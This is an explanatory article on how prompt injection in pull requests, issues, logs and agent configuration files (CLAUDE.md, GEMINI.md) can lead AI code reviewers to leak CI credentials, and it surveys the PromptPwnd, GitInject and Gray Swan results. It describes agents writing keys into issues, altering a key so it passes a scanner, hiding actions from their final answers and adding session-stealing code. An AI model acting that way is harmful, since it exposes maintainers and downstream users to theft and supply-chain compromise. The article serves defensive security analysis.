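# How prompt injection leaks secrets through the public output of AI reviewers

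## Automated jobs, secrets and AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a language model with access to tools. It reads proposed changes to a software project, or reports of problems with it, and writes back what it finds. Projects run these reviewers inside the same automation that tests and publishes their code, and that automation holds keys, passwords and access tokens. Much of what the reviewer reads comes from whoever proposed the change, who on an open-source project can be a stranger. Microsoft showed in a 2026 lab test that a stranger's text could get such a model to read and print one of these credentials. Anthropic, which makes the reviewer Microsoft tested, has since closed that gap. Whether the same attack would work on a given project depends on ordinary details of its automation.

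### From pull request to posted review

Most open-source projects keep their code in a repository, a shared folder with a full history of changes, on a platform such as GitHub. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people with write access can change it. Everyone else is an outsider, who can still submit text or code to the project. An outsider who wants to fix something works on a personal copy, or fork, and then opens a pull request, a proposed code change with a title and a description, submitted for review before a maintainer merges it. Outsiders can also open issues (bug reports and requests) and comment on other people's.

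GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, can react to all of this. A project keeps workflow files in its repository, and each file lists the events that start the workflow and the jobs to run. A job is a set of steps that run on the same machine, called a runner. Each step is either a script or an "action", which is packaged automation that many projects reuse. Every run on GitHub's own machines gets a new virtual machine. Until recently, jobs were predictable because they ran the tests or built the package the same way each time.

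Suppose a contributor corrects a date calculation in a small library and opens a pull request. *Codex GitHub Action*, OpenAI's guide to its ready-made action, has a sample workflow that shows what happens next. When the pull request opens, GitHub starts the first job on a new runner. The job copies the code onto the runner as it would look with the change already merged, and fetches the old and new versions for comparison. Then it starts Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a prompt. The prompt begins with the maintainers' own text, which gives the pull request number, the repository name and identifiers for the two versions, and tells Codex to review only what the pull request changes and to be concise. The workflow then adds a row of hyphens and, below it, the pull request's title and description exactly as the contributor typed them.

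This prompt doesn't include the changed code, so the model has to use tools to see it. Tools are operations the model can call, such as reading a file, running a command or posting a comment. For example, the model writes a request to open the date module, and the software around the model opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input. The model continues from there, perhaps by requesting the test file, until it produces a final message. A record of this whole sequence, including the tool results, is called a transcript. In OpenAI's sample, a second job posts the final message as a comment under the pull request.

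The work is deliberately split into two jobs. The first job runs the model and has permission only to read the repository's contents, so the model cannot use that job's token to change the project. The second job has permission to write comments, but it posts the message without checking its contents.

Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes a setup in which the model itself calls a tool to comment on particular lines of the change. The workflow must allow that tool by name. Unless the workflow also includes the setting that requests comments, the findings go to the run log, the job's printed record. Some projects give the agent more access. According to Microsoft, the same agent can modify files, create commits (saved changes) or open pull requests in advanced configurations.

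By default, both companies' actions run only for people with write access, and GitHub withholds secrets from many of the jobs that outsiders' pull requests start. A project that wants every outsider's contribution reviewed automatically therefore has to loosen at least one of these restrictions.

### How many projects use them

The best available count of workflow files that reference AI vendors' actions comes from *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), which ran attacks against live workflows in repositories created for the study. In September 2026, a GitHub code search returned roughly 30,300 files that reference Anthropic's action, 2,200 that reference OpenAI's and 1,600 that reference Google's.

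These are counts of files, not of projects or reviews. A file that references Anthropic's action may use it to write a daily report or to answer maintainers who mention it in a comment, and many of the files are probably in repositories that nobody else looks at. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) found 4,533 files from GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for writing AI jobs in ordinary prose, in 1,528 repositories. Excluding repositories with fewer than ten stars (bookmarks that roughly indicate outside interest) left 1,435 files in 365 repositories, a little under a third of the files. If the same share remained, there would be about 9,600 files that reference Anthropic's action, so the practice would still be common, though the two sets of files may not be similar.

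### What a job holds, and what a thief could do with it

A secret is a credential (a key, token or password) that lets its holder act with someone else's authority. GitHub's *Secrets* also uses the word for stored variables that maintainers create for an organisation, a repository or an environment within a repository. A workflow can read one only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. So, with one exception, a secret is in a job because somebody decided the job needed it.

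A reviewer's job needs at least a credential to pay for the model. OpenAI's action requires an OpenAI API key, the string that identifies the customer to the company's servers, and Anthropic's takes either an API key or a token tied to a subscription. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* reports a case from February 2026 in which someone ran up $82,314 in two days on the Google key of a three-person company that normally spent about $180 a month on Google services. The figures come from the developer's own Reddit post, but the practice is common enough that the security firm CrowdStrike has a name for it, LLMJacking, as Business Standard (2026) reports. CrowdStrike distinguishes it from "cost harvesting", where the attacker has no use for the model's answers and only wants to run up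 the victim's bill.

The exception is the GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub automatically creates one at the start of every job so the job can do things like fetch the code and post comments. The token works only for the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes, which is after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. What a thief could do in that time depends on the permissions the workflow gave the token. GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that an unrestricted token lets an attacker modify the repository's content, including its releases, which are the packaged versions users download.

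The token's short life gives only limited protection, because an attacker who can send the token directly to their own server can automate the theft and use it within fractions of a second. Leaking it through a comment is slower. In OpenAI's two-job sample, the first job's token would already have expired under GitHub's expiry rule when the second job posted the message, but the OpenAI key would still work.

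Some setups give the same process both credentials. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* has a sample job that sets the model key and the GITHUB_TOKEN as environment variables, which are named values that programs in the job can read.

Some projects add credentials to do things the basic setup doesn't allow. The GITHUB_TOKEN can't access a second repository, so some maintainers add a personal access token. The older, "classic" kind gives access to every repository its owner can access in their organisations, as well as all their personal ones, and GitHub advises against ever using it in a workflow. Teams that use the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud need credentials for that cloud. For these teams, an Anthropic guide from June 2026 recommends creating a custom GitHub App, which gives the automation a separate identity, and storing its private key in the repository's secrets.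 That key generates access tokens, so anyone who stole it could create new ones long after the job ended.

The damage from a leaked cloud credential depends partly on how the job obtained it. The same guide recommends that the runner prove which repository it is working for and receive temporary credentials in return, whereas a static key works until somebody revokes it. The damage also depends on what the credential's role permits. The guide's role for Google's cloud can only use Google's AI service, so a leak again mostly exposes the owner to a bill. A job that also deploys software may have a role that can reach servers and customer data.

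Publishing tokens are probably the worst to lose. They let a job upload a new version of a package to a public registry, from which other people's software may install it. A thief could upload a version with malicious code, and Isbarov and colleagues point out that compromising an open-source repository affects every downstream user of what it publishes. A reviewer doesn't need a publishing token, but Microsoft lists package publishing tokens among the things a runner may receive, and a project that reviews and releases in the same job runs the model in a job that holds such a token.

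Anthropic notes that a stolen credential stays valid after a maintainer deletes the repository secret that held it, so the owner also has to revoke the credential with the provider.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. A harmless example spread online after Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to a LinkedIn biography asking any language model to include a flan recipe in its message. NDTV's *Job Seeker Cameron Mattis Outsmarts AI Recruiters With Flan Recipe Trick* reports that a recruiter's message then arrived with a job opportunity and a full flan recipe. Mattis did not break into the recruiter's software, which read the instruction as part of the biography.

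A pull request's description is in the same position as that biography, because the model receives the maintainers' instructions and the contributor's words in one prompt. In OpenAI's sample, only a row of hyphens separates them.

Engineers have fixed this sort of problem before. Old telephone networks carried control signals on the same line as the conversation, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that whistling stopped working with SS7, a system that moved the control signals to a separate channel and became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Parameterised queries fixed it by passing the user's text in a form that the database never interprets as a command.

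No comparable fix exists for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, while a language model uses all its text the same way, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can train a model to favour some parts of the text over others, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish between them. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully cure prompt injection. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone can trick into using authority they don't have themselves.

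Developers put markers around each passage to show whether it came from the system's operator, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and training is supposed to make the model obey some sources and not others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these markers affect how the model represents text internally. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five kinds of marker, then trained simple classifiers to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could rely only on differences the markers caused.

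They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, a model whose internals are open to inspection. With the correct markers in place, the classifiers gave an average probability of 85 per cent that the model's own reasoning was reasoning. With all the markers removed, the average was 83 per cent. The way the passage sounded outweighed its label when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in markers for user text, as the classifiers still gave an 85 per cent probability that it was reasoning and only 2 per cent that it was user text.

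This confusion seems to affect behaviour a good deal. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70 per cent where it was highest. But when the same team hid a plain fake command in a web page, most of the models they tested ignored it at least 98 per cent of the time, although one gave in to 26 per cent of the attempts. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist such commands because they have seen similar attacks in training, rather than because they recognise where the text came from. If so, an attack with unfamiliar wording is more likely to succeed than these results suggest.

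Maintainers can try to help the model resist prompt injection. A newer edition of OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, from May 2026, tells maintainers to sanitise text from pull requests and check it for hidden passages before passing it to the model. Few seem to include a warning about prompt injection in the model's instructions. Khelifi and colleagues labelled a sample of 294 files from GitHub Agentic Workflows by hand, and only 9.4 per cent of the labelled workflows explicitly addressed prompt injection. That figure covers only the prose instructions, so a workflow without such a warning may still limit the model's tools and permissions in its configuration.

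## The five conditions for a leak

Prompt injection doesn't leak anything by itself. The recruiter's software obeyed Cameron Mattis's biography, and all that came of it was a flan recipe. For an outsider to get a secret through a job's public output, which is anything the job produces that outsiders can read, five things have to happen in the same attempt:

- Entry: text that an outsider wrote reaches the model during the job, either in the prompt or through a tool.
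- Compliance: the model follows some of that text as an instruction.
- Reach: the job holds a secret that the model can read, or copy into an output, with the tools it has.
- Publication: the secret, in its original form or an altered one, ends up in output that outsiders can read.
- Survival: an outsider can recover the secret from that output, and it still works when they use it.

Without both entry and compliance, the outsider has no control over what the model does. Without reach, the model has nothing to disclose. If publication or survival fails, the outsider gets nothing usable. Survival fails if redaction (removing or masking secrets before publication) makes the value unrecoverable, or if the credential expires before anyone uses it.

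### Why one missing condition is enough

Because a leak needs all five, it can't be more likely than the least likely of them:

P(leak) ≤ min(P(entry), P(compliance), P(reach), P(publication), P(survival))

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an outsider's issue always reaches the model, the model can always read a key, and its comments are always public. If the model follows the planted text one time in 50, the chance of a leak is at most 2 per cent per attempt. If the published key is also usable nine times in ten, regardless of how the model came to comply, the chance is 1.8 per cent.

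That multiplication works only if the two conditions are independent, and sometimes they aren't. In Microsoft's lab test, the planted text included an instruction to alter the key before printing it. According to Microsoft, the alteration removed an obvious sign that the text was a key, which would probably have made the model refuse to print it. It also got the key past GitHub's scanner, which matches known credential patterns. So that instruction made the model more likely to comply and the key more likely to survive. The upper limit still holds because it doesn't assume independence.

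Making one condition impossible protects a project much more than making it unlikely, because outsiders can keep trying. If the model has a one in 50 chance of complying with each attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in 100 independent attempts is about 87 per cent. If one condition is impossible, a leak can't happen, however many issues someone opens.

A leak has to be impossible for every secret in the job and through every public output. A job with two credentials, for example, can leak an expired one along with one that still works.

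### PromptPwnd

In December 2025, the security company Aikido disclosed a group of vulnerabilities it named PromptPwnd. Its main example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a workflow there that used a Gemini model to sort incoming issues. The workflow put each new issue's title and body into the model's prompt, so anyone with a GitHub account could add text to the prompt.

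Aikido's test issue began with a complaint about a login button. Below that was text written to look like extra instructions from GEMINI.md, the project's agent configuration file, which the agent's software loads as trusted guidance, and the model followed them.

The job held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could write to issues and pull requests. The model could use four shell commands, one of which edited issues. The model used that command to write the API key and the GITHUB_TOKEN into the body of the issue, where Aikido could read them. Daelman adds that the cloud token could have leaked the same way.

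Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. Underhill (2025) overstates the result in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* by writing that the model leaked the secrets into the public issue thread. The test shows that entry, compliance and reach could all be met at once in a workflow Google was using, and in the original repository the edited issue would have been public. Survival was tested least, because the values were readable but Aikido had no live Google key to try. A real API key would normally have worked until its owner revoked it.

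The GITHUB_TOKEN is a harder case because it expires when the job finishes. The job was still running when the model edited the issue, so a thief would have had only the rest of the run to copy the token and use it. Pillar Security's *My Agentic Trust Issues* shows that this can be enough time. It describes another attack on the Gemini CLI repository, in which a token stolen from the triage job could start other workflows. The attacker used it to start one that ran the attacker's code and exposed a second token, which could change the repository's contents. Pillar Security demonstrated this on copies of the two workflows.

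Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman doesn't explain what Google changed, so it isn't clear which condition the patch removed.

Aikido found the same pattern in workflows that use Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub AI Inference, a GitHub action that sends prompts to a model. It also warned about AI agents in GitLab, a rival platform with similar automation. These products aren't equally exposed:

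- Once a maintainer opens Claude Code's action to people without write access, Daelman reports, an attacker who can start the workflow can almost always leak a privileged GITHUB_TOKEN. This worked even when the workflow left the outsider's text out of the prompt, because Claude fetched the text with its own tools.
- Codex also has a safety setting that is on by default. A maintainer has to loosen both that setting and the write-access restriction before the attack works.
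- GitHub AI Inference becomes vulnerable when a workflow turns on an option that gives the model GitHub tools and a privileged token.

Aikido also claims that the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. It doesn't name them, and "affected" seems to mean that they had vulnerable workflows, since Daelman reports no theft from any of them. The Decoder describes the finding as a risk that Aikido's tests revealed. Daelman writes that only some workflows had confirmed exploit paths, and that some of the attacks required a collaborator's permissions. The claim is decent evidence that large companies set up their automation this way, but not of how many of them an outsider could have stolen secrets from.

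### The same attack with one condition missing

Google could have removed the entry condition by running the triage job only on issues from people with write access. The model would then never have read the planted issue. Just taking the title and body out of the prompt might not have been enough, because the model could have fetched the same text with one of its four commands, which displayed issues.

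If the model had not complied, it would have treated the planted passage as part of a strange bug report, sorted the issue and stopped. The credentials would still have been in the job when the next issue arrived. Compliance also varies a lot with the wording of an attack, so Google couldn't have inferred much about the next attempt from one refusal.

Without reach, the model could have followed the instruction exactly and edited the issue without leaking anything, because it would have had no credentials to put there. Removing reach would have been difficult, because the job needed one credential to pay for the model and another to edit issues. Some other part of the job would have had to hold both where the model's commands couldn't access them.

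To prevent publication, Google would have had to remove the commands for editing and commenting on issues. But one of the two remaining commands printed text, which can end up in the run log. If outsiders could read the log, Google would also have had to keep the credentials out of it.

The survival condition could still have failed after the model made the edit. If a filter had replaced both credentials with asterisks before they reached GitHub, the attacker would have seen only the asterisks in the issue. A filter that recognises only the usual form of a key would have missed an altered one, as GitHub's scanner did in Microsoft's test. Google could also have made the credentials useless by revoking them before the attacker used them.

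### Other ways to lose a credential

People often publish credentials by accident. In *28,000 Exposed Git Repositories Leak Credentials*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that researchers found active keys for Amazon's cloud, Stripe, OpenAI and GitHub in 28,000 repositories. AI agents can also make things public without an attacker. In a case reported by The Hacker News (2026), a developer at a large manufacturer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen, and the agent created a public repository under the developer's personal GitHub account.

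Accidents like these don't require entry or compliance with an outsider's instructions, so a project that stops strangers from triggering its reviewer is still exposed to them. Keeping secrets away from the model helps against both accidents and attacks, and so does redaction.

An attacker can also skip public output and have the model send the secret straight to a server they control. Microsoft describes three ways for the key to get out in its lab test: a request to the attacker's domain, an issue comment, and the run log, if the workflow prints the model's full output there. The request leaves nothing on GitHub for a filter to redact or a maintainer to notice. Blocking the runner's outgoing connections to unknown servers can stop the request but not the comment, since the reviewer has to be able to post comments. An attacker who uses a comment doesn't need a server, but maintainers can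 see the secret and revoke it.

Shell injection looks the most like prompt injection, because it can start with the same kind of post. Some workflows paste an issue's title or body straight into a script. GitHub inserts the text before starting the shell, the program that runs the script's commands, so the shell runs any command in the text as part of the script. No model is involved, so the attacker doesn't need to manipulate one.

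Someone tried this on a large scale on 1 September 2026. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report in The Register on research by the security company Radware, which identified at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, including those of Homebrew, discord.js and GitHub's own documentation. The attacker posted 77 of them within 43 minutes and the other six in the next two minutes.

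The posts came from 74 accounts. Many had genuine development histories, so Radware thinks the attacker had probably taken them over. It also suspects that one person was behind the whole campaign. Each post hid a command in an HTML comment, which doesn't show on the rendered page but is in the raw text that a workflow receives. The command collected the job's environment variables and tried to send them to the attacker's server.

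Radware examined logs from real runs and found evidence in two cases that the command had run. It couldn't establish whether the attacker gained write access or changed any code. The campaign shows that one person can try the same attack on dozens of well-known projects with little effort, which matters for AI reviewers too. It doesn't show how often reviewers leak secrets, even though Radware came across it while studying prompt injection.

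The two attacks also need different fixes. A workflow can prevent shell injection by passing the outsider's text in an environment variable, so the shell handles it as data. Failures to do this follow a regular enough pattern that a developer posting as rulestack wrote a 30-line check for them. Google's triage workflow already used environment variables for the issue's title and body. Daelman points out that this protected the script but not the model, which still read whatever the variables contained.

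### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Two well-known rules of thumb overlap considerably with these five conditions. The first comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three.

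One of Willison's examples resembles a leaking reviewer. A set of GitHub tools let an agent read both public issues, which an attacker could have written, and the user's private repositories. The agent could also create pull requests, which an attacker could use to get the private data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent to do no more than two of three things in one session: [A] process untrustworthy inputs, [B] access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three should run only with human approval of its actions or another reliable check.

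| Condition | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Untrusted content | [A] Untrustworthy inputs |
| Compliance | Assumed | Assumed |
| Reach | Private data | [B] Sensitive systems or private data |
| Publication | External communication | [C] Changing state or external communication |
| Survival | No separate item | No separate item |

Neither rule lists the model's compliance with injected instructions as a condition, because both are based on the assumption that some attack will eventually succeed. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

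The rules differ mainly in [C]. In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes Meta's addition of changing state. Microsoft found an example of the difference in a copy of an open-source documentation project, where an issue disguised as a feature request got an AI bot to add hidden code to a page and propose the change in a pull request. If a maintainer had merged it, the code would have stolen login sessions from the site's visitors. The bot didn't have to read any secrets, so neither the trifecta nor the five conditions would have flagged the attack.

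Microsoft recommends the Rule of Two for AI workflows. To apply it to a reviewer, a project can review only changes from people it trusts, keep secrets away from the model, or have a person approve each comment before the job posts it. The right choice depends on what the project needs the reviewer to do. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, the agent can read the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens an internal system.

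Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user approves a warning without reading it. Even a careful user could miss a key that the model had altered, because it might look like any other string in a technical comment.

Both rules treat getting data out as a single step. That makes sense for private data in general, because once a stranger has read someone's email, nobody can make it secret again. A credential is different because its owner can revoke it, and it may expire anyway. A reviewer that redacts its comments and holds only a token that expires within minutes has the same three properties as one that posts raw output and holds a permanent key. Both rules would flag them equally, although stealing a usable credential from the first would be much harder.

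External communication is also easy to overlook when the agent doesn't do the posting. In OpenAI's two-job sample, the model has no permission to comment, but a second job publishes the model's entire final message. Someone who checked only the model's own tools could wrongly conclude that [C] was missing.

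## How an outsider's text becomes an instruction

An AI reviewer has to read what strangers write, so in many projects entry is simply part of the job. An outsider's text can reach the model through:

- the title and description of a pull request
- the text of an issue, and comments on issues or pull requests
- hidden HTML comments inside any of these
- the change itself, including comments in the code and the messages attached to commits
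- material the model receives later in the job, such as web pages or the logs of a failed test
- agent configuration files that the pull request adds or edits

Attackers already hide instructions in comments. Microsoft began its research on Claude Code after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used several companies' AI tools. One attacker had put the instructions in an HTML comment inside an issue.

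Platform details unrelated to the model can determine whether an outsider's text reaches it. For their GitInject study, Isbarov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate possible attacks, including one on a workflow that repairs failing tests. That workflow gives Claude the raw logs, so a contributor could add a test whose error message contains instructions. When the researchers tried this from the repository owner's account, Claude followed the instructions in all five runs and moved a release label to unreviewed code. The job never started when they tried it from an outsider's fork, because the workflow checks the triggering event for a pull request and GitHub leaves that field empty for forks.

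### Why agent configuration files are different

Developers write agent configuration files to tell a coding agent about a project's conventions, such as how to run the tests. Anthropic's action instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, Codex searches the project's folders for AGENTS.md, and Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted memory.

Treating a CLAUDE.md file as the project owner's guidance is reasonable when the owner wrote it, but in a review job the author may be the outsider whose change is under review. Suppose a contributor includes a new CLAUDE.md in a pull request. The job works on the code as if it were already merged, so the new file is on the runner too. The agent's software finds the file and presents it to the model as the owner's guidance before the model has looked at the rest of the change and before any maintainer has approved anything.

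In Aikido's PromptPwnd test, the planted passage imitated GEMINI.md but was still part of an issue, and a more careful model could have treated it as issue text. Isbarov and colleagues argue that once the software has loaded a real configuration file, the model can't tell whether the owner or an attacker wrote it. Training a model to distrust pull request descriptions therefore doesn't prevent attacks through configuration files.

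The companies can't easily close it either, because the file is useful only if the agent follows it. During the study, the providers also expanded their formats from Markdown files to custom commands and custom tools, which created more places to put such instructions. The researchers didn't test these newer formats as routes for an attack.

### GitInject's live tests

For each live run, GitInject creates a public repository, adds the workflow and any secrets it needs, and submits the attack through a pull request, issue or comment. After the job finishes, GitInject checks the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers tried eleven named attacks on five workflows from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes another coding agent. They ran each combination five times. Some attacks targeted credentials, while others were designed to change the reviewer's verdict, list the owner's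 private repositories or run up the model bill.

A program checked GitHub for visible results, such as a token in a comment. A language model judged whether a review had missed a planted flaw, and the researchers checked all of its judgements.

Testing on live jobs matters because simulators get many of these cases wrong. The researchers ran 69 attack cases through three existing simulators and compared the predictions with what happened on GitHub. Of the 14 cases that worked live, one simulator, AgentDojo, predicted four, and the other two simulators predicted none. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight of the 55 cases that failed live. The simulators didn't reproduce the files and restrictions of a real runner.

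The researchers used the companies' own published example workflows for GitHub, with one change. They set Google's workflow to start on an event that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets, an option that Google documents with a security warning. The attack that stole the Gemini API key therefore applies only to projects that have chosen this option.

Fifteen of the 23 attack-workflow pairs succeeded against at least one model. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model by each route, excluding the billing attack and the tests on Cline.

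| Model | Description or issue | Agent configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Of the nine models in the table, six resisted every attack in a description or issue, but seven followed both attacks in a configuration file, including one that told them to publish a credential. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the attacks by both routes. GPT-4o mini was the only model that leaked a credential because of a description or issue. A description changed the verdicts of the two Gemini Flash models but didn't make them leak anything.

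The billing attack is an exception to this resistance, having succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used a very long description that asked the agent to keep working. The researchers count it separately because the model doesn't have to abandon its task.

The best evidence that the route matters comes from sending the same attack both ways. An instruction to reveal the Gemini API key failed in all five runs against each of the three Gemini models when it was in a description, and worked in all five when it was in GEMINI.md. The researchers made 14 such comparisons across the seven vulnerable models. In ten, the attack worked only from the configuration file, and in the other four it worked from both places.

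The exact wording mattered less than where the attack was placed. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote two of the attacks in ten ways for each route, and the researchers ran each version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version in a configuration file worked, and every version in a description failed.

The researchers also tried these two attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. When placed in CLAUDE.md, both attacks worked in all five runs on each platform, as they had on GitHub. When placed in a description, both failed every time on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the agent leaked a token in all five runs and changed its verdict in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives descriptions the same authority as configuration files, but they didn't inspect the agent to check. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves,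 using Claude Code, so the results don't apply to GitLab's own AI product.

### What five failed runs can show

A run of five failures is weak evidence that an attack never works. Isbarov and colleagues calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate, using a standard method called the Wilson score. For an attack that fails in all n runs, the upper end of that interval is:

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

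With five runs, the upper end is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4 per cent. An attack that works 43 per cent of the time would fail in all five runs about one time in 17. To bring the upper end down to 1 per cent, the researchers would need about 380 failures in a row.

Most of the true success rates are probably far from 43 per cent. GitInject tested more than 50 combinations of attack, workflow and model on GitHub five times each, and every combination either always worked or always failed. If many had success rates near 50 per cent, some would have given mixed results. A rate of 1 per cent is much harder to rule out, because an attack with that rate has a 95 per cent chance of failing all five times.

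The study's ten rewrites changed the phrasing of an attack but kept its aim, so they couldn't show how the model would respond to a different approach. GitInject's attempts to steal a token through an issue failed against all three Claude models, but Claude printed a key in Microsoft's lab test, where the planted text presented the request as a compliance review.

### A public competition with 271,588 attempts

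*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger test, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. They made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded.

Of the competition's 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents. Some of these copied real open-source repositories or the steps of a pull request review, with the attack in a place an outsider could control, such as a code comment or a description. Participants could see the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action they had to cause. To succeed, they usually had to make the model take that action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer.

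Some attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent of attempts, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent. Across all models, attacks succeeded least often in coding scenarios, at 2.51 per cent, compared with 4.82 per cent for agents using other kinds of tools. Dziemian and colleagues think the coding rate may be lower because those scenarios came from real transcripts and so looked more like the models' safety training.

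These rates don't directly measure the risk for an AI reviewer. The participants knew more than most attackers would, and the organisers asked companies to turn off the filters that normally surround some of the models, both of which probably raised the rates. But the requirement to hide the attack lowers them, and a thief who only needs a key to appear in public for a moment may not care about hiding it. Without that requirement, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and the more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in 1 to 3 per cent.

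An attack that works on a strong model is likely to work on others. Gray Swan reran 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44 and 81 per cent of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. With only small changes, one template that told the model it was in a simulation succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An outsider who doesn't know which model a project uses can therefore start with an attack that worked on a strong one.

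### Repeated attempts

If an attack works with probability p, and each try is independent of the others, the chance that it works at least once in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

The formula can overestimate what repetition achieves because real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded on the first attempt 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent. Some tasks are probably much harder to attack than others, so repeating a failed attack on them gains little.

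Still, 63 per cent is a high rate for a model that did better than its rivals. Attackers in the competition also showed little sign of running out of ideas, as successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model.

An outsider can make some of these attempts where the maintainers won't see them. A public repository's workflow file is public too, so an attacker can copy it into a private repository, add their own model key and practise there. Microsoft believes someone was already doing something similar with the documentation project described earlier, using a copy to find out which attacks worked. The project's maintainers might see only the final version.

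### Do better models solve the problem?

Evidence that newer models better resist prompt injection has grown stronger in 2026. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) reported that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 per cent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack on Anthropic's browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios.

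In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.0 per cent after 15 attempts for Claude Fable 5.1, and 0.3 per cent in coding scenarios. Gray Swan had added new attacks to the benchmark by then, and Opus 5's rate on the new version was 4.8 per cent. Part of that rise may come from another change to the test, which now let an older model answer some requests. Most models from other companies had rates between 24 and 53 per cent.

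But these benchmarks reuse attacks that people wrote against other models. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that adapts its attacks to the model's responses, and Anthropic reports results for two versions of it on the same 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, the earlier version succeeded in 2.68 per cent of attempts. The later version, which had longer and more varied training, succeeded in 90.93 per cent and broke every scenario at least once in 200 attempts. Against Fable 5.1, the later version succeeded in 56.87 per cent of attempts and broke 38 scenarios. Extra software that inspects tool results for injected instructions cut Fable 5.1's rate to 12.80 per cent, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios.

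Anthropic considers this test much more permissive than a real attack, because Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and risk detection each time they try. This is a fair reason not to treat 57 per cent as a forecast, but it applies less to public repositories, where attackers can read the setup and practise on a copy. The model and scenarios were the same for both Shade results, so the difference between them also shows how much a low score depends on the attacker.

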